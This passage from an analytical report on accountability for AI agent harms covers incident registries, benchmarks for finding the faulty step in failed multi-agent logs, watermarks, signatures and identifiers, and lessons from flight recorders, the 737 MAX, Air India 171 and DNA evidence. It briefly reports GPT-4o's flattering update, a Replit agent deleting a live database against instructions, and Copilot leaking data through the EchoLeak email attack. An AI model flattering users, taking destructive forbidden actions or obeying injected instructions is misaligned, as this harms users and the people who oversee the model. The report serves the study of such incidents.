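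Reasoning text is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Even investigators with complete access to the records may not be able to trace a problem to a single bad decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

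A more basic obstacle is that companies may delete logs before anyone asks for them, as the pharmacy could with Ben's. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing from approved customers unless the law required it.

The framework also covers management less fully than the aviation scheme cited as a precedent for it. That scheme has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence. The framework's three kinds of cause for agents include no equivalent level, so the analysis could miss a management decision like the one to drop the bank's review step.

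Winfield and Jirotka had made a similar proposal in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), arguing that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state. If a care robot ran into a patient, the recorder could show whether the robot had detected the patient and what it did next. This kind of evidence was needed in Elish's crumple-zone cases because it covers the machine as well as the operator.

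An ethical black box is harder to build for an online agent than for a robot, which can carry its own recorder. An online agent's records are split among the deployer, the model's provider and every service the agent used.

### What the public can find out

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source that the researchers could open and a supporting quotation. In 184 of the records, a real party suffered some consequence. Most of the others describe security weaknesses or research demonstrations.

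The registry's field for the agent's access to tools is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked. The researchers also marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself acted, a person acted on its output, or the AI was merely the target.

These gaps include much of what an outsider would need to know to judge whether anyone could have prevented the harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent evidently had permission to alter the database. To decide who should be held responsible for the loss, someone would also have to know who granted that permission, whether the task required it, and whether any safeguard was in place to prevent the deletion.

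The registry is not a representative sample. One independent research site supplied the most records, companies seldom publicise safeguards that worked, and the researchers searched in English. Their employer also sells security products for agents. But these biases mostly affect which events the registry includes. They are less likely to explain why details are missing from almost every type of event.

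### Naming the agent and the step

Even when a complete log survives, someone has to find the mistake in it. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents planning a trip. At step 73, the agent in charge of accommodation started treating nightly prices as the price of a two-night stay. Later agents checked the plan and corrected a different error in the budget, but not the pricing error.

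Researchers have built tests of whether software can find such mistakes automatically. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a test called Who&When, with 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made its decisive error. If Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, an error by agent i at step t is decisive when

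Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that error corrected) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. This is a but-for test applied to a single step.

A language model that read the whole log at once had the best result for naming the agent, at 53.5 per cent, but named the right step only about 9 per cent of the time. A model that read one step at a time had the best result for naming the step, at 14.2 per cent, but named the right agent only about 32 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have found the right step about 12 per cent of the time.

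Scores have since risen a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3 per cent for the agent and 52.7 per cent for the step on the same logs. The method uses a newer language model to map which earlier steps each step relied on, then follows suspected errors through the map.

Other tests give very different results. To build Who&When Pro, researchers planted one error in a run that had succeeded and kept the log only if the run then failed, so they knew the cause for certain (*ReCast*, 2026). The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the planted step in 91 per cent of the text logs. It also came first in that paper's comparison on natural failures from TraceElephant, a test from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but found only 27 per cent of the faulty steps there.

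| Test | Type of failure | Average steps per log | Method from | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 14% |
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | Deng and colleagues | 53% |
| Who&When Pro (text) | Planted | 6 | Duan and colleagues | 91% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | Duan and colleagues | 27% |
| TraceElephant, with replay | Natural | 27 | Chen, Wang and colleagues | 33% |
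| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 24% |

The natural failures have both longer logs and messier causes, so the table can't show which matters more. Planted errors may also be unusually easy to recognise. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the logs, their method still found 87 per cent of the planted steps. When they tested it on types of agent software missing from its training data, it found 49 per cent, about the same as always choosing the last step. An investigator facing an unfamiliar system should therefore expect results closer to the lower figures.

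Sometimes people can't agree on which step caused a failure either. In LongRCA Bench, two people independently labelling the same log chose the same step only 40 per cent of the time, and in 38 per cent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Agreement was much higher in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026). On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its annotators scored 0.91 on logs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding logs averaging 120. Some failures evidently do have a step that most careful readers would pick.

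Finding a fault depends heavily on what the log contains. With full records, the main method that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested found the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving only the outputs, these figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. A company that handed over only its agents' outputs would make the fault much harder to find.

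The tests also define the cause of a failure differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because it came earlier and correcting it would have made the task succeed. TraceElephant assigns the failure to the checker, because the task was still recoverable until the checker missed the mistake.

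In a lawsuit, that choice could decide who gets the blame. If the developer supplied the first agent and a bank supplied the checker, the two definitions would point to different companies given the same evidence. If the checker were a person, such as the loan officer who spent four seconds on Ana's file, the TraceElephant rule could turn that person into a moral crumple zone.

### Signatures, watermarks and identifiers

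Before anyone can ask for a log, they have to know whose system was involved. Provenance tools help with this, and different tools identify different parties.

A signed content credential is a record attached to a file, such as an image, that describes how someone made or edited it. The signer, often the maker of a camera or an AI tool, adds a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the file or the record. But a screenshot doesn't include the credential, and many websites remove it from uploads. The signature also proves only that someone with the signer's key signed the record, so it would still look valid if the signer lied or someone stole the key.

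A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive some copying. In one common design for text, the software uses each word to choose a random half of the vocabulary as "green" for the next word, and nudges the model towards green words. Someone with the key can count them. An unmarked text of 200 words should have about 100 green words, and the chance of it having 140 or more is below one in ten million. An unmarked 20-word answer would reach the same proportion, 14 green words, about 6 per cent of the time. A watermark would therefore be weak evidence about a one-line reply like the one Ben might have received. Paraphrasing can also remove a watermark, and people can use models that don't add one.

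When a watermark works, it usually identifies the company whose model produced the text. It doesn't normally show who requested the text or what prompt they used, so it is more likely to lead an injured person to a developer than to a user.

An agent can attach a signed identifier to its requests, much as a car carries a number plate. If the agent damages a website, the website's owner can report it, and the company hosting the agent can look up the account behind the identifier. Canaries, the planted markers described earlier, are meant to make agents without identifiers traceable too. Identifiers work best on operators who aren't trying to hide, because others can omit the identifier, steal someone else's or open an account under a false name.

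Even a correct identifier tends to direct attention to the user, because accounts belong to users. If an attacker had exploited EchoLeak, an identifier would have led to the employee whose Copilot sent the confidential data, even though that employee would not have had to click on the malicious email. Microsoft could fix the weakness, and did so after researchers reported it.

In other cases the account does lead to the right person. Ezell and colleagues mention Buck Shlegeris, who in 2024 asked an agent he had built to connect to another computer on the same network. The agent then changed that computer's settings until it no longer worked. Shlegeris had given the agent the ability to run commands and left it unsupervised, so he was its deployer as well as its user and could have prevented the damage. An identifier would name the account holder in both cases, but only the fuller records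 of permissions, prompts and tool calls would show how the cases differ.

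## The historical record of flight recorders

Winfield and Jirotka modelled their ethical black box for robots on the flight recorder, which airliners have carried for more than sixty years. An airliner normally has a data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and engine thrust, and a voice recorder, which stores the crew's conversation and other cockpit sounds. In some crashes these recordings have led investigators to look beyond the pilots to the manufacturer, but in one recent crash they have so far drawn suspicion towards the captain, who died.

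### From four lines on foil to 88 measurements

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then a US regulator, first ordered airlines to fit crash-proof recorders in the early 1940s. It gave up in 1944 because nobody could supply a suitable device, and a second attempt failed in 1948. A third rule, in 1957, gave airlines until July 1958 to put a recorder in every aircraft over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet (Grossi, 2006, *Aviation Recorder Overview*).

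The early recorders scratched lines on a strip of metal foil to show altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. The foil moved six inches an hour, so the last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch, which investigators read through a microscope. They could see that an aircraft had dived, but not whether a pilot had pushed the controls forward.

In 1964, the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued a rule requiring airlines to fit voice recorders by 1966 or early 1967, depending on the type of aircraft. The recorders were meant to keep only the last 30 minutes of conversation.

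Data recorders improved slowly. In 1972 the FAA began requiring many more measurements, including the position of the flight controls, but only on aircraft types certified after September 1969. Airlines could therefore keep buying new Boeing 737s, an older type, with recorders that met only the 1957 standard. For 30 years the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its predecessor asked for better recorders. The FAA repeatedly refused because of the cost, and these refusals limited which causes of a crash investigators could prove. Airliners built since August 2002 must record 88 measurements.

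### What pilots feared

When the FAA proposed voice recorders in 1963, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, expected employers and regulators to use the tapes against pilots. According to ALPA's *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004), the union asked for a rule limiting the tapes to accident investigation and keeping them from the public.

It got part of what it wanted. *Written Statement of Christopher Julius, NTSB* (Julius, 2004) recounts that the FAA promised not to use the recordings in its own penalty cases but explained that it could not bind the courts. The FAA also let airlines install a "bulk erase" button, which crews could use to wipe the tape after a safe landing. This protected pilots from managers who might want to listen to an ordinary flight, but it also destroyed evidence of mistakes that had not yet caused a crash.

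Congress added protection in 1982 by barring the NTSB from releasing the tapes. The NTSB could publish only the relevant parts of a transcript, and had to do so within 60 days. Congress later dropped that deadline so that the transcript would come out with the rest of the evidence. The change addresses the problem Elish saw in the Uber case, where the damaging video came out first.

The 1982 law did not cover copies held by airlines. In 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on takeoff at Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the wing flaps, and 14 people died. After the NTSB returned the tape to Delta, a Texas court ordered the airline to give it to a local television station, and the evening news played it. The crew could be heard chatting when they should have been preparing for takeoff. The NTSB blamed the crew's poor discipline and a warning system that failed to alert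 them, but it also listed as a contributing factor Delta's slowness in improving its procedures and training, which no cockpit tape could have captured.

Pilots were furious, and in 1990 Congress restricted the use of recordings in lawsuits. A judge must first listen to the tape in private, and can give it to a party only if the published transcript and other available evidence are not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then forbid the party to share it with anyone who doesn't need it for the case. ALPA, the pilots' union, had wanted to keep the tapes out of lawsuits altogether, but that raised a constitutional problem because a party might be unable to defend itself without them.

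The 1990 law kept the tapes of US crashes off television, at least up to 2004, when ALPA wrote its account. It did much less about the union's original fear, because prosecutors could still use a recording against a pilot. Employers could too, unless a union contract forbade it, and many pilots had no such contract.

### Two investigations of the same crash

A serious crash usually leads to a safety investigation and, separately, to court proceedings over blame and liability. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the global standard for accident investigations, the sole aim of a safety investigation is prevention, and it may not apportion blame or liability. In the United States, a claimant cannot use the NTSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but can use many of the facts its investigators collected.

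A finding about causes can still show readers whom to blame, and Canadian law openly accepts this. Johnson and Holloway explain in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* that Canada's Transportation Safety Board is not allowed to assign fault, but must report causes fully even if readers might infer fault from them.

The main argument for the separation is that people reveal more when what they say won't be used to punish them. A mechanic who admits skipping a check may prevent the next crash, but could lose a job or a lawsuit. In *Study Urges Application of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Methods*, Enders (1993) describes how about 25 airlines outside the United States were already analysing recorder data from routine flights to find dangerous habits early. In the United States, fear of lawsuits and penalties had held back the exchange of safety information.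 Every successful programme depended on confidentiality, so the study recommended separating crew names from the data and destroying all identifiable data as soon as possible.

Once an airline has destroyed the names, it cannot use the data to punish a pilot unfairly, but an injured passenger also cannot use the data to prove that the airline knew about a dangerous habit. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for preventing accidents.

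The separation is also incomplete. Annex 13 lets a country release cockpit recordings if the appropriate authority decides the benefits outweigh the harm to the current investigation and future ones. According to Julius, the United States has formally notified other countries that its law differs, partly because its courts can order disclosure.

### Pilot error in the statistics

Official findings named pilots about as often as recorders improved, according to Boeing figures that Enders reproduces. Investigators had identified the main cause of 122 accidents that destroyed US commercial jets between 1959 and 1991. In 86 of them, or 70 per cent, it was the flight crew. For the last ten of those years, the figure was 21 out of 29, or 72 per cent. If recorders had moved responsibility away from pilots, that share might have fallen.

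Boeing had an obvious stake in these results, and a table that lists one primary cause per accident leaves out everyone else who contributed. Enders points out that many causes attributed to crews began elsewhere, such as in maintenance, management or a design that made the crew's mistake possible.

The share of accidents involving pilot error did fall later. In *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) examined NTSB reports on 558 US airline accidents from 1983 to 2002, including those in which people were injured on the ground or in turbulence. They found pilot error in 180.

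| Period | Accidents with pilot error, per 10 million flights | Accidents without pilot error, per 10 million flights | Share with pilot error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–87 | 14.2 | 19.8 | 42% |
| 1988–92 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 36% |
| 1993–97 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 31% |
| 1998–2002 | 8.5 | 25.2 | 25% |

The share of accidents involving pilot error fell for two reasons. First, pilot error contributed to fewer accidents, especially those that followed a bad decision about the weather, which became 76 per cent less common. Baker and colleagues think better cockpit displays and training probably explain much of this improvement. Second, accidents to aircraft that were parked or being pushed back from the gate, which pilots seldom cause, became much more common. If the rate of accidents without pilot error had stayed at 19.8, the share would have fallen only to 30 per cent.

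Both changes could have happened even if investigators were as inclined to blame pilots as before. Baker and colleagues also left out organisational causes, so their figures can't show whether responsibility moved from pilots to managers.

Johnson and Holloway did count organisational causes. They reviewed 26 major NTSB aviation reports from 1996 to 2003 and classified 48 per cent of the causes and contributing factors as organisational and 37 per cent as human error. They summarise this work in the introduction to a later paper, *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*. Their preliminary comparison with 1976–84 found that the organisational share had risen and the share of operator errors had fallen, though human error rose again in the reports from 2004 to 2006.

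In 27 Canadian reports, by contrast, human error was the most common main cause, accounting for 56 per cent of main causes by one analyst's count and 75 per cent by the other's. Company management made up about 1 per cent of main causes but 27 per cent of contributing factors. More of the Canadian accidents involved private pilots in small aircraft, where there is less of an organisation to blame. The two analysts also disagreed about what counted as a contributing factor, with one finding 35 and the other 71.

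The shipping results suggest that recorders may not be the main reason investigators look at organisations. In 22 NTSB reports on maritime accidents from 1996 to 2006, about 53 per cent of causes and contributing factors were organisational, slightly more than in aviation, although international rules only began to require comparable recorders on large ships in 2002. Investigators who routinely ask about training, staffing and regulation can evidently find such causes without an aircraft-style recorder.

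None of these studies isolates the effect of recorders. That would require comparing similar accidents with good and poor recordings to see whether investigators reached different conclusions. The FAA's rules created a possible comparison, because they required aircraft built before and after October 1991 to record different numbers of measurements, but Baker and colleagues did not use it. Individual crashes give a better idea of how a recording changes a conclusion, although they are too few to show how often this happens.

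### The pilot or the rudder

On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Its rudder, the hinged surface on the tail that turns the nose left or right, had swung fully to the left. The data recorder stored only 13 kinds of measurement, which did not include the positions of the rudder or the pedals that control it. Investigators therefore could not read directly from the data whether a pilot had pressed the left pedal or the rudder had moved on its own.

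Boeing tended to blame the pilot, and ALPA the rudder. An earlier 737 crash, at Colorado Springs in 1991, had left even poorer recorded data, and the NTSB had closed that case without finding a cause. Then in 1996 the crew of a third 737, flown by Eastwind Airlines, recovered from a similar movement and landed safely, so investigators could interview the pilots and examine the aircraft. Laboratory tests also showed that a valve in the rudder control could jam and make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command.

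In 1999 the NTSB concluded that this had probably happened to Flight 427. The FAA later required a new rudder control system on the 737, and Boeing agreed to pay for it.

The party that could have prevented the crash was therefore held responsible, but only after more than four years and partly through luck. If the Eastwind aircraft had also crashed, investigators would have had another incomplete recording and no witnesses. The NTSB had asked the FAA to have better recorders fitted to every 737 by the end of 1995, but many older aircraft did not have to meet the new standard until August 2001.

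John Cox, a USAir pilot who took part in the investigation for ALPA, told an NTSB hearing in 2004 that a cockpit video might have led to exactly the wrong conclusion, though others have argued that it would have solved the case. The video would have shown a foot on a moving pedal, but not whether the pilot was pushing the pedal or the pedal was moving the foot. ALPA was campaigning against cameras, but Cox's argument is sound. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the force that pilots apply to the controls, which is the last of the 88 items on the FAA's list.

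### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and early suspicion fell on the airline and its crew. Divers recovered the data recorder within days. It showed that two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air had disagreed by about 20 degrees, and that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

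The recorder stored the pilots' adjustments separately from the automatic ones, which prevented a long dispute over who or what had moved the controls. The automatic adjustments came from MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like older 737s. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

Even so, the same recording could support a case against the pilots. It also covered the aircraft's previous flight, when the same fault occurred and the crew switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down. After Indonesia's investigators published their first report, Boeing pointed to the earlier crew's success. But that crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and neither crew knew that MCAS existed.

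On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed and killed 157 people. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft within days, and data from Flight 302's recorders then showed a pattern similar to that of the first crash. Indonesia's final report on the first crash named nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, a badly calibrated sensor, maintenance failures and the crew's handling of the emergency.

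The flight recorders showed what the MCAS software had done, but the evidence of what Boeing had known about it came from company documents. These included 2016 messages in which Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, described problems with MCAS in a simulator and said he had unknowingly lied to regulators.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to defer the prosecution if Boeing paid $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty. Airlines received $1.77 billion, and $500 million went to the families of the 346 victims, about $1.4 million for each victim. In 2022 Boeing paid another $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg paid $1 million, to settle Securities and Exchange Commission allegations that they had misled investors. Neither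 admitted or denied the allegations.

Forkner was the only employee prosecutors charged over the crashes. His defence argued that engineers had never told him how far they had extended MCAS and that the government was looking for a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. He had not designed the software or approved its reliance on a single sensor, but he had left some of the most quotable written evidence. A message log can evidently make an employee easy to trace, just as a cockpit tape can with a pilot.

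After a panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing committed a further $1.1 billion to penalties, victims' families and safety improvements. The judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 but objected that the agreement did not secure the necessary accountability.

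The two crashes therefore shifted accountability to Boeing as a company. The grounding alone cost it an estimated $20 billion or more, far more than any criminal penalty, so its incentive to prevent another such crash came mostly from lost business. No court has convicted any individual of a crime over the design.

### One sentence from Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. A month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) said in a preliminary report that the fuel switches for the two engines had moved to "cutoff" within about a second of each other. The AAIB also paraphrased an exchange in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

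The AAIB did not identify the speakers or quote their exact words. The captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, soon came under suspicion. In an early assessment, US officials judged that the recorded conversation supported the view that he had cut off the fuel, according to Claims Journal's *Air India Crash Probe Enters Final Stages After Cockpit Recorder, Psychology Reviews* (2026). The AAIB responded that it was too early for definite conclusions.

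The data recorder shows that the fuel control switches changed position, but not whether a person moved them. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported that the Indian government said in July 2026 that investigators had found nothing wrong with the mechanism that locks the switches in place. They were still examining the thrust control module. A working lock makes it less likely that the switches slipped, which strengthens the suspicion that a person moved them, but it does not show which pilot acted or why.

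The AAIB has also conducted a "psychological autopsy", an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind, but has not said whose. Its assessment of organisational factors was still unfinished in July. The AAIB told India's Supreme Court that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". It was defending its inquiry in a lawsuit by the captain's father at the time, but the designers of no-blame investigations wanted to avoid this effect on witnesses.

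Secrecy has made the problem worse. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) quotes the AAIB as saying that Indian law absolutely bars it from giving cockpit recordings to the public or an outside committee. The public therefore has the paraphrase and the leaks, but not the tone, timing or surrounding words that might confirm or weaken the case against the captain. American law would normally have kept the transcript private until most of the other factual reports were ready.

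The final report on the Air India AI 171 crash is late. The AAIB expected to have a draft in October 2026. On 18 November, the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished and asked for an adjournment of two to three weeks (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). A lawyer for the petitioners told the court that the report was still not public (Mohanty, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, 2026). The judges are waiting for the report before they decide on further action, including the petitioners' demand for an independent inquiry (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*).

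| Crash | Whom or what people suspected first | Who bore responsibility afterwards | Could that party have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAir 427 | A pilot or the rudder | Boeing, which paid for a new rudder control system | Yes, with a valve that could not reverse the rudder |
| 737 MAX | Lion Air and its crew | Boeing, but no convicted individual | Yes, by comparing both sensors and telling pilots about MCAS |
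| Air India 171 | No single party | The captain in press reports, but nobody officially | Only if he moved the switches |

These differences depended on whether the recorder separated the pilots' actions from the aircraft's, not on how much data it captured. The MAX recorder separated them for the movement that caused the crashes. The Air India aircraft recorded far more data than USAir 427 did, but in both cases the recordings did not establish whether the pilots or the aircraft had acted, and people turned to theories about the pilots.

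### Copying the arrangement for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. It could recommend repairs without waiting for a court to decide fault, and engineers might speak to it more freely if it had no power to punish. But the history of flight recorders suggests that copying only the no-blame investigation would leave out much of what made aviation companies answer for their designs.

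Investigators traced the MAX crashes to MCAS, but Boeing paid because of prosecutions, regulatory action and lawsuits. An AI safety board would also need a separate system for holding companies responsible, with courts able to use the facts the board collected. American law on cockpit recordings offers a useful precedent. A party to a lawsuit cannot get the recording from the NTSB, but it can request it from the airline or other owner under the conditions of the 1990 law. Giving evidence to the safety investigator therefore doesn't put the company's own copy out of litigants' reach. Without a similar rule for AI, a developer could give its most damaging records to the board and then claim they were confidential.

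The cockpit laws restrict disclosure of voices and images, which mostly expose pilots, the people most likely to become a moral crumple zone. They give less protection to instrument data, which can expose a manufacturer. An equivalent rule for AI would protect private chats and employees' statements but let injured people obtain model versions, system prompts, safety settings and tool calls. A rule that kept all incident records secret would mainly protect the developer and the deployer.

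Aviation investigators can take the recorder from the wreckage and read it in their own laboratory. Most records of an AI agent are on servers that belong to the companies under investigation. Routine deletion can destroy these records, much as a flight recorder's bulk erase button can, but it happens automatically. An AI board would need the power to order companies to preserve records as soon as it heard about an incident.

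The board would have to leave most incidents to someone else. Baker and colleagues studied 558 airline accidents, about 28 a year, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues counted an average of more than 800 AI incidents a year. Aviation boards also have to choose which minor events to investigate. Canada's board received reports of 1,812 accidents and 1,374 incidents in 2002, and Johnson and Holloway's sample of its major investigations contained only 27 reports for 1996 to 2002. A board for AI would probably investigate a chatbot that harmed thousands of patients, and might have time for a lending system that wrongly refused thousands of borrowers, but it would almost certainly not investigate a single refusal like Ana's.

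## The historical record of DNA evidence and of the Post Office's computer records

A misleading record can do even more damage in a criminal court than after a plane crash, because the person blamed can go to prison. In the United States, DNA tests have cleared hundreds of wrongly convicted people, but the officials who helped convict them have seldom faced any penalty. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people based partly on records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, many of them for stealing money that had never gone missing.

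### What a DNA match shows

Analysts compare DNA at a set of places in the genome, called markers, where people tend to differ. If a suspect's DNA matches DNA from a crime scene at these markers, the suspect could be its source. The match doesn't show when or how the DNA got there, or whether anyone committed a crime. If two people agree that they had sex but disagree about whether both consented, a DNA match can't resolve the disagreement.

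A match can also mislead people about whose cells were found. Suppose the police recover a partial profile that one person in a million would match, and search for it among ten million people. They should expect about ten matches by chance. If the source of the cells is also among them, there will be about 11 matches, each with roughly a 9 per cent chance of being the source. A prosecutor who told a jury that there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the cells came from someone else would be badly wrong.

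What matters is how likely the suspect was to be the source before the test:

odds after the match = odds before the match × 1,000,000

If the search alone picked someone out of ten million people, the odds that they are the source are about 1 to 10 million before the match and about 1 to 10 after it. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same match would raise them to a million to 1.

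In 1999 British police arrested Raymond Easton for a burglary about 200 miles from his home because his DNA matched DNA from the scene at six markers. A random person had a one in 37 million chance of matching. Easton had advanced Parkinson's disease and could hardly dress himself. A test of more markers cleared him. The national database then held about 700,000 profiles, so a single search for a profile this rare had about a 2 per cent chance of producing a false match, and a thousand such searches would produce about 19 false matches.

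Full modern profiles use many more markers, so chance matches between unrelated people are now extremely unlikely. Chance matches remain a problem for partial profiles and mixtures of several people's DNA. A tool that searched for the cause of an AI harm would have a similar problem. A data attribution method that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless documents would still flag about 20 in a collection of 200,000.

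### How an innocent man's DNA reached a murder victim

Even a correct match can point to the wrong person. The Marshall Project's *Framed for Murder By His Own DNA* (2018) describes the case of Lukis Anderson, a homeless man in San Jose, California. In November 2012, a group of men broke into Raveesh Kumra's mansion, ten miles away, and tied and gagged Kumra, who suffocated. A laboratory found Anderson's DNA on Kumra's fingernails, and prosecutors charged Anderson with murder, which could have carried the death penalty. Anderson, who drank heavily and had memory problems, told his lawyer that maybe he had done it.

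Anderson's medical records showed that he had been in hospital. An ambulance had taken him there at 10:45 that evening, almost unconscious from drink, and he stayed until morning. The intruders had arrived at the mansion no earlier than 11:30. The lead detective later noticed that the paramedics who picked up Anderson had examined Kumra about three hours afterwards. They had probably carried Anderson's DNA to Kumra on their clothes or equipment, perhaps on a device that clips onto a patient's finger.

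The laboratory correctly identified whose DNA it was. The police then looked for facts that fitted the match, and found that Anderson had once been in the same jail as a friend of another suspect. Without the DNA, they would have had no reason to look at Anderson. But in the same case, early database matches also led the police to two men whom juries later convicted.

Experiments show that DNA moves easily. In one, volunteers sat together and shared a jug of juice for 20 minutes without touching one another. A third of them ended up with another volunteer's DNA on their palm. Another study found other people's DNA on the fingernails of about one person in five. German detectives spent years hunting a supposed serial killer because the same DNA had turned up at 40 crime scenes. They eventually traced it to a worker at the factory that made their cotton swabs.

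More sensitive tests can make this problem worse, because they detect the few cells that a handshake or a paramedic's glove might leave behind. Forensic scientists usually testify about whose DNA they found and leave the jury to decide how it got there. Account identifiers for AI agents leave a similar gap.

Anderson was lucky that a hospital with no stake in the case had kept a record of where he was. He spent almost half a year in jail and received no compensation.

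### What DNA testing changed

The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University now lists 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, cases in which DNA testing after a conviction helped to clear the person convicted. The Innocence Project, a legal nonprofit, analysed the first 375, which run from 1989 to 2020. Its *DNA Exonerations in the United States* reports that those people had served an average of 14 years in prison and that 21 of them had spent time on death row. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 69 per cent of the convictions.

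The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 cases in detail and, in *Introduction*, describes the work as sobering. Eyewitnesses identified the wrong person in 76 per cent of them, according to a New York Times review excerpted in HealthWorks Collective's *criminal injustice*. The police often influenced the witness, for instance with a line-up in which the suspect stood out. The review also reports flawed testimony in 61 per cent of the trials in which a forensic analyst appeared for the prosecution. In 21 per cent of the trials, informers lied about what they had heard from a cellmate.

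DNA testing could expose these errors because it didn't depend on the witness, the informer or the police. Before DNA testing, juries had few ways to check a confident identification. The Wilson Center's list also includes more than 100 cases with false confessions. In nearly all of them, the confession contained details that prosecutors said only the real offender could have known. An innocent person would usually have had to learn such details from someone else, probably the police.

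DNA exonerations are a biased sample of wrongful convictions, since a DNA test needs biological evidence, which offenders often leave in rapes but rarely in frauds. They make up only about 15 per cent of all US exonerations, according to the Innocence Project's *Research Resources*. The evidence also has to survive, and its loss or destruction accounted for 29 per cent of the cases the Innocence Project closed between 2004 and mid-2015.

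The greatest benefit of DNA testing may come before trial. In a 1995 study of about 10,000 cases that FBI laboratories had tested during investigations, the results ruled out the suspect more than a quarter of the time. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three universities, lists every known exoneration since 1989. Its researchers wrote in a 2022 report that testing before trial had cut a common error, the conviction of innocent Black men for rape after white victims misidentified them, to a fraction of its former level (report attached to Weinstock Paredes, 2023, *Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes*). This reduction did not require punishing police officers or prosecutors.

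The number of new exonerations of all kinds has fallen recently. The Registry's annual report for 2024 counted 147, according to MSUToday (2025). The 2025 report counted 97, the lowest in any annual report since 2013, according to HL (2026), a forensic science blogger, although the Registry expects to add cases it has not yet discovered. The fall could mean that courts are convicting fewer innocent people or that fewer innocent prisoners are managing to prove their innocence, and the totals alone don't show which.

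### How often the real offender was found

Clearing an innocent person doesn't necessarily shift the blame to the real offender. In *Identifying and Charging True Perpetrators in Cases of Wrongful Convictions*, Weintraub and Bernstein (2020) studied 367 DNA exonerations and found that DNA had identified a real offender in 185 of them, about half. Some of these cases share an offender, because courts had convicted several innocent people of the same crime.

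Prosecutors often did not charge the offenders they could identify. Of 149 identified offenders whose cases the researchers could follow, 75 faced charges for the original crime. Another 25 could not be charged because they had died or the legal time limit had expired. Of the remaining 49, 20 were already in prison for other crimes, and the researchers could find no explanation for 25. They estimated that 344 offenders had committed the crimes in all the cases, and could confirm charges against only about 22 per cent of them.

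Delay did other harm too. By the Innocence Project's count, the offenders whom DNA eventually identified committed at least 154 more violent crimes, including 36 murders, while innocent people were in prison in their place. The count includes only crimes that led to convictions.

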